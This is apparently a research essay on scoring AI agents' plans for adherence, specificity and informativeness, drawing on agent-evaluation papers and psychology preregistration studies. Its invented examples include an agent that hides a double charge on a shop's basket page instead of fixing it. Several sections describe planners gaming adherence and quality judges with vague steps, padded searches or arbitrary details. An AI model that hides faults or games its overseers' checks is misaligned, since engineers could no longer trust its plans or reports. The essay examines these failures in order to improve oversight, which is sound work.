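In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. By the end, the two lists may be identical, even though only the man's list guided what he bought.

The difference becomes clear when a list doesn't match the basket. Suppose the shopper's list includes coffee, but he has picked up tea. The mistake is in the basket, and he should go back for the coffee. If the detective has written "coffee" when the basket contains tea, the mistake is in the list, and the detective should correct it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a difference in "direction of fit".

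A plan that guides the executor is like the shopper's list, and a plan that the planner rewrites after each step is like the detective's. An adherence score cannot tell them apart because it depends only on the plan and the trajectory:

adherence = M(plan, trajectory).

If the two lists are identical and the basket is too, M gives the same result for both. The formula doesn't represent which came first, or whether one would have changed if the other had.

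Recording when the planner wrote each version would expose a plan written or revised after the action, but not one that only predicts what the executor would have done anyway. Such a plan is like a list written the night before by a detective who knows the shopper's habits. The list could be accurate, but it would have no influence on the shopping.

To separate prediction from guidance, a developer has to see what happens when the plan changes. Here are two executors with invented numbers:

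| Runs out of 100 that match the plan | "Correct the delivery calculation" | "Correct the discount calculation" |
|---|---|---|
| Executor that follows plans | 90 | 90 |
| Executor that works from habit | 90 | 5 |

A developer who tries only the first plan gives both executors an adherence score of 0.90. The second plan shows the difference between them.

Liu and colleagues made such a change by putting patching before reproduction in the plan, but Devstral-small kept reproducing the bug first. A run that sticks to the standard order gets three of the four phases in the new order, so it scores 0.75 for order compliance. Devstral-small also averaged 0.75 in the runs that fixed the bug, compared with 0.99 when it received repeated reminders of the standard plan. Much of that 0.99 therefore came from habit. Plans still had some effect, since Devstral-small reproduced bugs less often when the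 plan left that step out than when it had no plan.

DeepSeek-V3's results are harder to interpret because it often went straight from navigating to patching, as the reordered plan specified, but also did this with no plan. It fixed 196 bugs under the reordered plan, compared with 191 under the standard plan. When Liu and colleagues kept only the bugs with consistent results across repeated runs, the difference disappeared, at 38% against 38.3%. A changed plan tests whether the executor follows it only if the change goes against what the executor usually does.

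*Knowing What to Solve Before How* made a larger change, replacing each preplan after training with one from a different problem. Accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 97.2% to 46.8% for one model and from 84.8% to 27.8% for another, so the models clearly used the preplan. But replacing the preplan with generic text that had no content lowered accuracy by only 2.2 to 6.4 percentage points across four models. The right preplan therefore had some influence, but the models could get most of what they needed from the problem or their training.

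The detail in the preplan may matter even less for some models. Llama3.1-8B did slightly worse with the correct preplan's sentences reordered (57.8%) than with the empty text (59.4%), which is odd if it relied mainly on their content.

Liu and colleagues recommend training models to follow the plans they receive instead of building a fixed workflow into the models. An adherence reward can help only if some of the training plans go against the model's habits. Devstral-small already scores nearly full marks for following the order of the standard plan, so rewarding it for that order would teach it little about following plans.

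### Is a purely predictive plan a fault?

Suppose the engineer finds that the agent's plans have no influence on its actions but are usually accurate. The plans are still useful to her. If a plan shows that the agent will hide the second charge on the basket page, she can stop the run before the agent changes the code. For that purpose, an accurate prediction is better than a sensible plan that the executor abandons halfway. The adherence reward is also reasonable here, because it trains the planner to predict better.

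A reward for matching favours predicting the most common outcome. In the earlier example, the executor corrects the delivery calculation in 60 runs, corrects the discount calculation in 30 and hides the charge in 10. If the planner can't tell in advance which kind of run it is facing, it earns the most reward by naming the delivery calculation every time. The engineer then gets no warning of the 10 runs she would have stopped, even though average adherence could be quite high.

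The planner might do better if it had some sign of what the executor was about to do, which is plausible when they are the same model. It could also list all three outcomes with their odds, which would be more informative. But an adherence judge may count any of the three as a match, and the planner would then get the same reward even if the odds weren't useful.

The other objection is that a predictive plan lets the engineer decide whether the run goes ahead but gives her no control over what the executor does. She can replace the change to the basket page with a correction to the delivery calculation, but an executor that works from habit will still hide the charge.

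Anscombe discusses a related puzzle about a man who directs a project without seeing it. He knows what is being done because he gave the orders, but it is unclear how this can be knowledge if nobody carries them out. An engineer who approves a plan and turns to other work is in a similar position. If the plan guides the executor, she has good reason to believe that the work is going as agreed. If the plan only predicts what the executor will do, she should trust it only as far as past predictions have been right.

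Asking the planner for her reasons doesn't settle whether her plan guides the executor or only predicts what it will do. Anscombe distinguishes expressions of intention from estimates of the future by how people justify them. For example, "The code adds the charge again whenever the basket changes" is a reason to edit the delivery calculation, while "Most runs edit that module first" is evidence about the executor. But *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* suggests that Anscombe does not take this contrast to be a full account of the difference. A planner can also write a convincing reason for an edit that the executor was going to make anyway, so the engineer still has to change the plan and see what the executor does.

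Whether prediction is enough depends on what the overseer can do with the plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the engineer is supposed to send plans back with corrections, which is useless if the plan can't change the agent's actions. A monitor that can only stop a run or let it continue could work with plans that only predict what the agent will do. But the predictions would have to be accurate in the few runs that should be stopped, and those runs barely affect the average adherence score.

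## Specificity: measuring how much a plan rules out

An adherence reward gives planners an incentive to rule out less, so a developer who uses one also needs to measure how much each plan rules out. The developer can require plans to take a fixed form, ask a judge whether a plan is specific, or test whether the judge rejects trajectories that don't belong to the plan. Scientists who publish study plans in advance have also developed ways to score how specific those plans are.

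### Requiring a fixed form

The simplest rule is that every step must name the thing it acts on, the tool it uses, the result it should produce and what would count as failure. For the shop's bug, one step might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object | the code that calculates the delivery charge |
| Tool | the test runner |
| Expected result | a test that removes an item and puts it back finds two charges |
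| Failure | the test finds only one charge |

The last two fields account for most of the plan's specificity, because they rule out every run in which the new test passes on the buggy code. Liu and colleagues' program would accept those runs.

A program can check that a plan has the right form. *DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026) uses such a check when training the planner of the research-report system mentioned earlier. Each plan is a graph of searches, intermediate summaries and one final answer. A search has a query and a list of points that the results should cover, and a summary has a statement of what it needs to establish. If the graph contains a loop, an unknown kind of step or a second final answer, the plan gets no reward.

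Plans that pass this check earn more for covering the right topics and for searching widely. Part of the breadth score is 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of searches, so going from two searches to ten raises that part from 0.5 to 0.9. The coverage score takes the best match for each topic, so an extra search never lowers it. The planner also earns credit for queries that differ from one another, which an irrelevant query usually does. The planner therefore has a reason to pad its plans with extra searches, though it gains nothing at this stage from making them easy.

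There is some evidence that a strict form improves plans. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, had a small model, GPT-5 nano, plan 104 tasks on live websites. It wrote some plans as ordinary text and others in PDDL, a formal planning language in which each action comes with conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that should follow. Another model call then compared the plans with ones based on human annotations:

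| | Ordinary text | PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps (human plans: 3.04) | 5.51 | 4.39 |
| Human steps that the plan matched exactly | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Human steps that the plan split into several | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Planned steps with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 15.4% |

The formal plans were shorter and closer to the human ones, but writing a plan formally doesn't correct a misreading of the task. One task was to find Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015. The ordinary plan filtered for cars from "2014 and earlier", and the formal plan filtered for "before 2015". Both leave out the lower limit and the final year, so the formal step will return the wrong cars even though it is precise and well formed.

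A planner rewarded for filling in the form can also fill it with trivia. It could name the delivery module as the object, the file viewer as the tool, "the file opens" as the expected result and "the file does not open" as the failure. The program would find an entry in every field, but almost no run could fail the step. Splitting the plan into many such steps would make it look thorough, though it would still rule out very little.

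### Asking a judge whether the plan is specific

A judge can read the entries as well as check that they exist. In one version of DeepEval's *Plan Quality* metric, the judging model Jev answers three questions:

- whether the plan would fully accomplish the task if the agent carried it out as written, which counts double
- whether every step is specific enough to execute, necessary and in a logical order
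- how good the plan is overall, on five levels from inadequate to excellent

The second question addresses vagueness directly, but the first can outweigh it. For example, carrying out the plan "find the cause of the double charge and fix it" would by definition fix the bug, so the answer to the first question could well be yes, though the answer to the second should be no. If Jev rates the plan as weak, the second-lowest level, and the levels are evenly spaced, the score is (2 × 1 + 0 + 0.25) / 4, or about 0.56, which passes the default threshold of 0.5.

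Suppose a plan names the delivery module, describes the test and specifies the correction, but omits the refund the customer also asked for. The answer to the first question is no, the answer to the second is yes, and the overall rating might be good, worth 0.75. The score is (0 + 1 + 0.75) / 4, or about 0.44, which fails. A general promise is hard to fault for missing a requirement, because it doesn't mention any.

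The second question also combines several faults into one answer, so a plan with one redundant step gets the same "no" as a plan in which every step is vague. Once one step has failed, the planner isn't penalized further on this question for making the others vague too. Scoring each step separately would fix this but bring back the incentive to split easy steps.

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives figures on how reliable such judges are. Its framework, Agent GPA, uses separate Claude 4 Sonnet judges for plan quality and plan adherence, each giving marks from 0 to 3. The quality judge checks whether the plan breaks the goal into as few workable subtasks as possible, chooses suitable tools and has the right level of detail. The adherence judge compares the agent's actions with each planned step.

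The researchers ran each judge five times on 59 trajectories from an agent that answers research questions. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They also compared the judges' marks with a human annotator's marks, which a second person verified.

| | Quality judge | Adherence judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across runs | 0.628 | 0.827 |
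| Average spread of a trajectory's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.171 | 0.082 |
| Correlation with human marks | 0.672 | 0.917 |
| Same mark as the human, after merging the two middle marks | 69.5% | 86.4% |

The quality judge did worse on every measure. Jia and colleagues then used a program that repeatedly rewrites a judge's instructions and keeps the versions whose scores vary least. This raised the quality judge's agreement across runs to 0.814, almost level with the adherence judge. But the program selected only for consistency, and a judge can be consistently wrong. The rewritten instructions also tended to have more detailed and explicit criteria, which makes them easier for a planner to learn to game.

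Run-to-run noise is easier to fix than consistent error. If the errors are independent, averaging five marks cuts the quality judge's spread from 0.171 to about 0.076, slightly below the spread of a single adherence mark. Averaging doesn't help when the judge makes the same mistake every time, such as mistaking confident detail for a good plan, and training will tend to produce plans that exploit that kind of mistake.

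The quality score's lower correlation with human marks matters more if that score is supposed to stop planners from gaming an adherence score. Suppose a planner makes its plans vaguer, and the human marks fall by one standard deviation for quality and rise by one for adherence. If the judges' marks are roughly linear in the human marks, the quality score falls by 0.672 standard deviations on average and the adherence score rises by 0.917. With equal weights on the standardised scores, the reward rises by about 0.25, even though there is no net gain in the human marks.

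A developer could cancel this by giving quality about 1.36 times the weight of adherence. But the correlations come from agents that were not trained against these judges. Training would favour plans that the quality judge overrates, so the correlation would probably fall and the right weight would change. Even a reliable quality score might not favour plans that work, because judged quality tracked success only weakly on the household tasks described earlier.

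This comparison has limits because plan quality covers much more than specificity, and specificity alone may be easier to judge. Flaws in the plan itself were also rare in these trajectories. Of the 281 errors that human annotators found, 14 concerned plan quality and 65 concerned adherence. The quality judge caught 10 of the 14, and the adherence judge caught 58 of the 65.

### Counting the wrong trajectories that a judge accepts

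A more direct test uses the adherence judge itself. The developer collects trajectories that the executor produced for other tasks or under other plans, and asks the judge whether each one follows the plan in question. If the judge accepts most of them, the plan rules out very little. The acceptance rate converts into a score in bits:

specificity = −log₂(trajectories accepted / trajectories shown)

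Each bit means the plan rules out half of the remaining trajectories. If the judge accepts 80 of 100 unrelated trajectories, the plan scores 0.32 bits. If it accepts 3 of 100, the plan scores 5.06 bits. A plan that every trajectory satisfies scores 0.

A sample of 100 trajectories gives only a rough figure for very specific plans. If the judge accepts 3 of the 100, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.6% and 8.5%, which corresponds to a score of about 3.6 to 7.3 bits. If the judge accepts none, the formula gives infinity, and a developer can conclude only that the plan probably scores at least 5 bits. The sample is large enough to tell an empty plan from a specific one, but not to rank specific plans.

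The choice of trajectories matters more than their number. In the invented figures below, the first set of trajectories comes from 100 other bugs. The second set is the 100 attempts at the shop's bug described earlier, of which 60 corrected the delivery calculation and 10 hid the charge.

| Plan | Accepted from other bugs | Bits | Accepted from this bug | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate | 80 | 0.32 | 80 | 0.32 |
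| Change the code so that the customer sees only one charge | 3 | 5.06 | 100 | 0 |
| Correct the delivery calculation | 3 | 5.06 | 60 | 0.74 |
| Hide the second charge on the basket page | 3 | 5.06 | 10 | 3.32 |

A developer who used only trajectories from other bugs would give the second plan more than 5 bits for restating the task. Comparing the plans with attempts at the same bug reveals this, and also shows that "correct the delivery calculation" mostly describes what the executor does anyway. But the plan that hides the charge, the worst of the four, gets the highest score because few runs do that.

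Attempts at the same task are also easy to collect. If training makes sixteen attempts at each task, each with its own plan, the judge can compare every plan with the other fifteen trajectories. That takes 240 judgements per task on top of the usual sixteen. With only fifteen trajectories to compare against, the measured specificity can't exceed about 4 bits. If the planner writes almost the same plan every time, most plans will score close to 0, which is arguably the right result for a planner that has settled on one generic plan.

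A harder test would use trajectories that nearly follow the plan. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built a set of these to test whether judges can pick the better of two trajectories. Some of the worse trajectories contain mistakes that agents made naturally. Others are good trajectories that the researchers altered, for instance by dropping a constraint, corrupting a dependency between steps or making the agent continue with an outdated plan after the user changed a requirement. Every kind of judge they tested struggled, and accuracy fell sharply on long trajectories.

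That experiment measured which trajectory a judge prefers, not whether the judge wrongly accepts one as following a plan, so the two results may differ. The researchers made some of the near misses by keeping the agent's tool calls and changing only what it wrote. A test of adherence should do the reverse, keeping the agent's commentary and changing what it did, so that the agent still claims to be correcting the delivery calculation while it edits the basket page.

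### Vacuity checks in hardware design

Engineers who verify computer hardware also encounter rules that are too easy to satisfy. They use model checking, in which a program works out whether every possible behaviour of a design obeys a rule, such as "every request eventually gets a reply". A design that never sends a request passes only because the rule never applies, and this pass may hide a fault that stops the design from sending requests.

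Beer and colleagues (1997) developed a way to detect these passes, which they called vacuous, and Kupferman and Vardi later extended it to a wider class of rules. It works by changing one part of the rule and checking the design again. If the design still passes when "gets a reply" is replaced with something impossible, the reply had nothing to do with the first pass.

A developer can do the same with plans by keeping the trajectory, replacing one step of the plan and asking the judge to score it again. Suppose the plan is "correct the delivery calculation, or do whatever else works", and the run corrected the delivery calculation. If the developer changes "delivery" to "discount", the run still follows the plan, so naming the module did not affect the score. This test needs one extra judgement per step, which takes much less compute than the earlier test of changing the plan and running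 the executor again. However, it only shows whether the step affects the score, not whether it affects the executor.

A developer can test whether a step in a plan matters by replacing it with an impossible step and checking whether the run still follows the plan. This check misses some empty plans. If the developer replaces "fix as appropriate", the run no longer follows the plan, so the vague step seems to matter. Counting the trajectories that the plan wrongly accepts would catch this step, because nearly every run fixes something in a way that someone could call appropriate.

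The check can also flag useful steps as empty. Suppose a plan contains the step "if the test points to the discount module, make the correction there". In a run where the test points to the delivery module, the developer can replace the correction with anything and the score won't change. The step is still a commitment, and it would matter in other runs. A developer should call a conditional step empty only if changing it makes no difference across many runs, including some in which the condition holds.

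### Plans that scientists publish in advance

A preregistration is a research plan that scientists post publicly before they see their results. It is meant to stop them from trying several analyses and reporting whichever gives the most striking answer. This requires a plan that settles the choices in advance and scientists who keep to it. In *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues score the first requirement as producibility, which is how far someone could carry out the study from the plan alone, and the second as consistency between the plan and the published study. In *Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues point out that preregistration can prevent questionable practices only if plans do well on both.

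Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, scored only the plans. By their standard, a good plan describes every phase of the study in detail, leaves each part open to only one interpretation, and rules out doing anything else. For example, "we will use the Rosenberg self-esteem scale" names the scale but leaves the researchers free to drop some questions or combine the answers in whichever way gives the best result.

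They listed 29 choices that researchers could exploit and scored how well each plan restricted them. For unusual data points, a plan scores 0 if it doesn't mention them, 1 if it describes them too loosely to reproduce, 2 if it defines them and states how the researchers will handle them, and 3 if it also excludes every other method.

The researchers compared 53 plans written in a format with little guidance and 52 written on a form with 26 detailed questions. The median score was 0.57 out of 3 in the first group and 0.81 in the second, and the highest scores were 1.05 and 1.47. The detailed form was associated with better plans and may have improved them, but most plans still left most choices open.

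The gains were largest where the form had a direct question. The average score for stating what would count as a statistically meaningful result rose from 0.17 to 1.08, and the score for handling missing data rose from 0.19 to 0.76. Neither format had a prompt about what to do if the statistical assumptions failed, and both scored close to 0 on it. A required form for an agent's plan will probably have the same effect, so a developer who wants to know which files the agent will leave alone should include a field for them.

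Researchers chose their own format, so careful researchers may have preferred the longer form. It also came with a chance of winning $1,000, which required passing a review that checked only whether the answers were complete. The longer form brought up blinding, which means hiding from participants or experimenters who is in which group. Researchers who answered that it didn't apply usually scored 0, while plans that never mentioned it usually counted as "not applicable", so the scoring favoured leaving it out. DeepEval has a more extreme version of this problem, since it gives a perfect score to an agent without a plan.

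Heirene, LaPlante and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistration specificity and adherence*, scored both qualities. They took 53 preregistered studies of gambling and marked the plans with Bakker and colleagues' scale:

| Format | Plans | Median specificity, from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Little guidance | 5 | 0.59 |
| AsPredicted, a shorter form | 5 | 0.83 |
| The 26-question form, in any version | 42 | 0.90 |

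The pattern matches the earlier study, although two of the groups are very small. Twenty of the plans had a published article or draft, and 13 of those had undeclared departures from the plan. The average was 2.25 undeclared departures per article. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) covered only adherence, in 27 preregistered studies from a leading psychology journal. Two studies had no departures from their plans, and nine had departures but disclosed none of them.

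Heirene and colleagues' way of marking adherence would improve most of the agent metrics. For each choice, the coders recorded whether the study matched the plan, departed from it openly, or departed without saying so. If the plan was too vague for them to decide, they recorded that they could not tell. An adherence judge for agents could do the same, marking "fix as appropriate" as "cannot tell" instead of a match. Those answers would need to stay in the average, because otherwise a planner could keep one easy, definite step, make the rest vague and score 1.

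Their figures also suggest that specificity need not be harder to judge than adherence. In a trial on four plans and their articles, agreement between two coders was 0.859 on specificity and 0.809 on adherence, measured with the same statistic as the Agent GPA judges. The trial was small, and the coders were experts who spent about an hour on each plan's specificity. They also answered narrow questions about particular choices, which is probably easier than rating a whole plan. Agreement was much lower on a broader question. Bakker and colleagues' coders gave the same mark 75% of the time but agreed on how many hypotheses a plan contained only 14% of the time.

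A checklist like this can also be gamed. The highest score in Heirene and colleagues' sample was 2.64, about three times the median, and it went to a plan that two of the researchers had written specifically to score well. That plan may have been excellent, since meeting every criterion does rule out many choices. Still, the result shows how much a score can rise when the writer aims for it, as a planner in training always would.

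The most useful item for agents may be the requirement that a plan exclude everything it doesn't list. None of the plans that Bakker and colleagues scored promised to leave out additional outcomes, perhaps because the researchers who wrote them thought this was obvious. An agent's plan needs to state it, because adherence judges often ignore extra actions. "Change no file outside the delivery module" is only seven words long, but it rules out hiding the charge on the basket page, and a program can check it from the list of changed files. A planner could game this too, by promising not to do things the executor would never do, such as deleting the customer database.

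### Irrelevant detail and details that turn out wrong

The easiest way to raise a plan's score in bits is to add something arbitrary. Suppose the planner writes "name the new test file basket_check_0417, then fix the bug as appropriate". None of the 100 comparison runs will have used that file name, so the plan probably scores at least 5 bits. The executor can follow it every time, so adherence is perfect, but the plan doesn't tell the engineer which code will change.

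A developer could expose this with near misses, by taking a run that followed the plan and changing only a decision that the engineer cares about, such as editing the discount module instead of the delivery module, while keeping the file name. If the judge still accepts the run, the plan doesn't constrain that decision, even if it specifies the file name. Someone has to list the decisions that matter for each kind of task, much as Bakker and colleagues listed their 29 choices, and a planner will have little reason to be specific about anything missing from the list.

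Relevant detail can also cause trouble if the planner guesses it. A plan that depends on ten independent guesses, each with a 95% chance of being right, has only about a 60% chance of getting them all right. Aghzal and colleagues observed that plans in ordinary text often included assumptions about a website that might not hold. In one, the human step "add the highest rated activity to your wish list" became an instruction to open the activity's page and click a control named "Save to Wishlist" or "Add to Wishlist". If the site has only a heart-shaped icon, the executor has to depart from the plan or search for a button that doesn't exist, and an adherence reward encourages it to search.

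Finer steps sometimes helped. When the planner split a human step that the executor couldn't carry out, the executor managed the smaller steps in 68% of cases for ordinary plans and 73% for formal ones. But splitting a step that was already compact could make it harder to carry out. The executors also had many problems that no plan would fix. Even among the human plans, GPT-5 nano completed only 38.5% in full.

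When an attempt failed, the researchers let the model replan once, using what it had learned about the website. The agents then completed more steps and more tasks, even though the new plans matched the human ones less often. Exact matches fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary text and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in PDDL. If plans had been scored by similarity to a reference written in advance, the revised plans would have scored lower even though they drew on more information and worked better.

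*A template and tutorial for preregistering studies using passive smartphone measures* similarly allows that exploratory studies may need less specific plans, provided the researchers make clear which decisions they left open. An agent could likewise label its guesses and say what will settle them, as in the earlier plan to correct whichever module the test points to.

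## Informativeness: measuring what a plan adds for its reader

A plan's informativeness is how much it tells a given reader beyond what the task already told them. Unlike specificity, it depends on what the reader knows and can work out. Suppose the plan for the shop's double delivery charge is "the code adds the charge again whenever the basket changes, so correct the delivery calculation". An executor that has never seen the shop's code learns where to look, while one that would have found the fault in its first few minutes learns almost nothing.

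Plans have two kinds of reader, and a plan can help one without helping the other. The executor needs something it can act on, while the overseer needs to know what the executor will do.

### Uplift for the executor

The simplest measure for the executor is uplift:

uplift = success rate with the plan − success rate without it

With invented numbers, the plan above might do this for two executors:

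| Executor | Without the plan | With the plan | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Large model | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

An empty plan has about zero uplift for both. A bad plan, such as one that sends the executor to the wrong module, can have negative uplift even if the executor follows it perfectly.

Measuring uplift takes many runs because success varies from run to run. For an executor that solves a task about half the time, the typical error in the estimate is about 0.41 from three runs with the plan and three without, 0.22 from ten of each and 0.05 from two hundred of each. It therefore takes around two hundred of each to tell a plan that raises the success rate by 0.1 from a useless one.

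*CRISP* (Vetzler, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) tests plans for mathematics and programming problems after a judge model has approved them as clear, concise, coherent and complete. The researchers had Llama-3.1-70B attempt each problem ten times with the plan and ten times without, and discarded plans that lowered the number of correct answers. This removed 1.6% of the mathematics plans and 7.6% of the programming plans. Some of the discarded plans were probably harmless, since a plan that has no effect on a problem the model solves half the time would fail this test about 41% of the time. Still, a plan that a judge approves can make the model following it less likely to solve the problem.

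### Two executors in EAGLET

Si and colleagues designed their planner's reward to avoid crediting a poor plan when a capable executor succeeds anyway. Their training method, EAGLET, uses two frozen executors, Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it that further training had made much better at the tasks. The two share an architecture and original training, so that differences in the reward reflect task skill and not, for example, how much text each can process.

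Each executor attempts the task once with the plan and once without it, and then

gain = 1 if it completes more of the task with the plan, otherwise 0

credit = gain × (1 + α)^(n − m)

where n is the number of actions it took without the plan, m is the number it took with the plan, and α is 0.2. The plan's reward is the sum of the two executors' credits, plus 1 if the output has the right format.

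Suppose the weak executor fails after 20 actions without the plan and succeeds after 12 with it. The credit is 1.2⁸, or about 4.3. If the strong executor succeeds both times, the credit from it is 0, even if the plan halved the number of actions it needed. On household tasks, which an executor either completes or doesn't, no plan can earn credit from an executor that solved the task unaided. The weak executor is there partly to give credit to good plans that the strong one didn't need, but this makes much of the reward depend on what helps a weak executor.

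The rule gives 0 to both useless and harmful plans, and when it compares only one run with the plan and one without, luck can easily change the score. If an executor succeeds half the time without a plan, a useless plan earns credit in 25% of cases, and a plan that raises the success rate to 70% earns it in 35%.

The method still worked reasonably well. On household tasks with GPT-4.1 as the executor, the average reward out of 100 was:

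| Planner | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 75.5 |
| Trained by imitation only | 79.6 |
| Also rewarded for one executor's completion rate | 81.5 |
| Also rewarded with EAGLET's two-executor rule | 84.0 |

GPT-4.1 took no part in training the planner, so the plans were useful beyond the two executors that scored them. The last step of 2.5 points combines several changes. Removing the bonus for saving actions (α = 0) gave an average of 83.2, so that bonus accounts for about a third of the improvement. Setting α to 1 made runs slightly shorter but less successful.

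### Uplift and quality in TraceLift

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, use a single frozen executor and combine uplift with a judgement of the text. In their method, TraceLift, a planner writes out its reasoning about a mathematics or programming problem, and the executor turns it into an answer or a program. The executor makes three attempts with the reasoning and three without, and

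uplift = (share of attempts solved with it) − (share solved without it)

reward = 0.5 × result + 0.5 × quality × uplift

The result is 1 if the executor's final answer or program is correct and 0 otherwise. A separate model gives the quality score, which runs from 0 to 1. Han and colleagues trained that model on 6,000 groups of texts, each with one sound piece of reasoning and several versions with a deliberate flaw, such as a missing case or a wrong formula. The model scores the reasoning without seeing whether the executor succeeded.

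Here is what the formula gives for some invented texts:

| Text | Uplift | Quality | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and useful | 0.67 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Careless but useful | 0.67 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Clear but not needed | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Careless and harmful | −0.67 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Clear but harmful | −0.67 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.30 |

The last two rows look odd because the better-written text loses more. A well-written text that misleads the executor may deserve a bigger penalty, but the rule also lets a planner reduce its penalty by writing badly on problems it can't help with.

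Han and colleagues compared this with rewarding only the result. Each figure below is the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks:

| Model | Programming, result only | Programming, TraceLift | Mathematics, result only | Mathematics, TraceLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.28 | 54.89 | 64.72 | 69.23 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 32.49 | 34.45 | 22.13 | 23.82 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.88 | 68.32 | 71.50 | 72.34 |

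The gains are modest but appear in every column. They didn't come from longer reasoning, since TraceLift's reasoning averaged 136 tokens, compared with 166 for the planner rewarded only for results.

The most useful comparison replaced uplift with a direct reward for the quality score. On programming with Qwen2.5-7B, this scored 51.55, below the 52.28 from rewarding the result alone. Han and colleagues explain that a text can be coherent and still be too abstract for the executor to use. Keeping uplift but dropping the reward for the result scored 52.69, because a text can improve an executor's chances and the executor can still write a wrong program.

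Measuring uplift with five attempts each way gave 53.18, worse than the 54.89 with three, even though more runs should make the measurement more accurate. Han and colleagues suspect the extra averaging hid small differences between texts, but the drop may also just be chance.

Subtracting the success rate without a plan doesn't change the order of plans for the same task. *Plan Then Action* (2025) describes a reward that ranks plans by how likely the model is to answer correctly once it has the plan, and ranking them by uplift would give the same order. The subtraction would therefore have no effect on training algorithms that compare attempts at the same task. It matters in EAGLET, where the rule turns the difference into a yes or no, and in TraceLift, where the difference is multiplied by the quality score. It also matters when a developer compares plans across tasks, because a plan for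 an easy task would otherwise look better than a plan for a hard one.

### What the executor could have seen for itself

A low uplift may mean that the plan is poor or that no plan could have helped. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check for the second possibility in simulated robot control. The executor moves a robot arm based on camera images and an instruction. The plan is a short list of numbers that settles a decision, such as which of two identical cubes to pick up. The paper's redundancy principle is that a plan helps only as far as it carries information that is relevant to the decision and that the executor can't get from its observations.

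To score redundancy, they train a simple predictor to guess the decision from the executor's own internal summary of the image and instruction:

redundancy = 1 − H / ln m

where m is the number of options and H is the predictor's average error on new cases, measured as minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual decision. If the predictor can only guess, H equals ln m and redundancy is 0. If it is always certain and right, redundancy is 1. With two options, a predictor that gives one of them 90% and is right 90% of the time has an H of 0.325, so redundancy is about 0.53.

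For the shop's bug, redundancy is high if the customer's report and the code both point to the delivery calculation, so a plan that names the delivery module adds little. The instruction "Don't touch the discount module, because another team is replacing it this week" adds more, because the executor can't learn that from the code.

In one of three tests of the principle, Cercola and colleagues varied how evenly the training examples were split between two identical cubes. Planning over several options beat committing to one only when the choice was really open. In another test, they hid the target object partway through a task. A robot that kept to its earlier plan outperformed the unmodified model by up to 36 percentage points, but the advantage disappeared when the object stayed visible or vanished late.

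The third test is the most relevant to following plans. The instruction told the robot to pick up a bowl without saying which one, and the plan named the bowl. The researchers first trained on examples of what the model tended to do anyway, then on pairs of examples that showed opposite choices in the same scene. Among runs in which the robot managed a grasp, the results were:

| Training examples | Redundancy | Reached bowl 1 when the plan named bowl 1 | Reached bowl 1 when the plan named bowl 2 | Difference |
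|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own habits | 0.47 | 89.7% | 70.6% | 0.19 |
| Opposite choices in the same scenes | 0.00 | 97.4% | 32.8% | 0.65 |

After the first kind of training, the robot usually went to bowl 1 regardless of the plan, like the executor in the earlier example that corrects the delivery calculation out of habit. When the scene no longer predicted the choice, the robot relied much more on the plan. This fits the earlier point that an executor learns to follow plans only if the training plans go against its habits.

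The score is better for ranking than for setting a threshold. Across five mixtures of the two kinds of example, lower redundancy always went with stronger control among successful grasps. But on that smaller set of tasks, three ways of estimating redundancy for the original examples gave 0.06, 0.14 and 0.23, rather than 0.47. The researchers had also preregistered four predictions about the size of the effects, and none came true.

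Giving the robot a plan also lowered its rate of successful grasps by about 0.27, even when the plan contained information that the scene did not. A plan can therefore strongly influence what an executor does while making it succeed less often. An overseer may still want that plan, which is one reason uplift is the wrong measure for her.

### Bits for the overseer

After reading a plan, an engineer should be less surprised by what the executor does. One way to measure this is

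information = log₂ [ P(trajectory | task, plan) / P(trajectory | task) ]

where P(trajectory | task, plan) is the probability of the trajectory for someone who knows the task and the plan, and P(trajectory | task) is its probability for someone who knows only the task. The unit is the bit. One bit means the plan doubled the probability of what happened, and zero means it made no difference. A negative value means the plan made the actual run look less likely than before.

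Suppose an executor can fix a bug by its default route or by an unusual one, and there is a plan for each:

| | Plan for the default route | Plan for the unusual route |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the route without the plan | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the route with the plan | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Bits if the executor takes the route | 0.25 | 3.81 |
| Bits if it doesn't | −2.00 | −1.66 |
| Average bits | 0.14 | 2.17 |

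An adherence reward gives the first plan a higher score, because the executor follows it 95% of the time and the second only 70% of the time. But the engineer already expected the default route, so the first plan barely changes her view. The second plan gives her information she would have been very unlikely to guess, and it is still informative on average when the runs that depart from it are counted.

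The average of this quantity over all the plans a planner might write for a task, and all the runs that might follow, is the conditional mutual information between trajectory and plan, given the task. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) similarly defines the usefulness of a chain of reasoning as its conditional mutual information with the correct answer, given the question. *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) turns the log ratio into a reward for a model that reasons before it produces an image.

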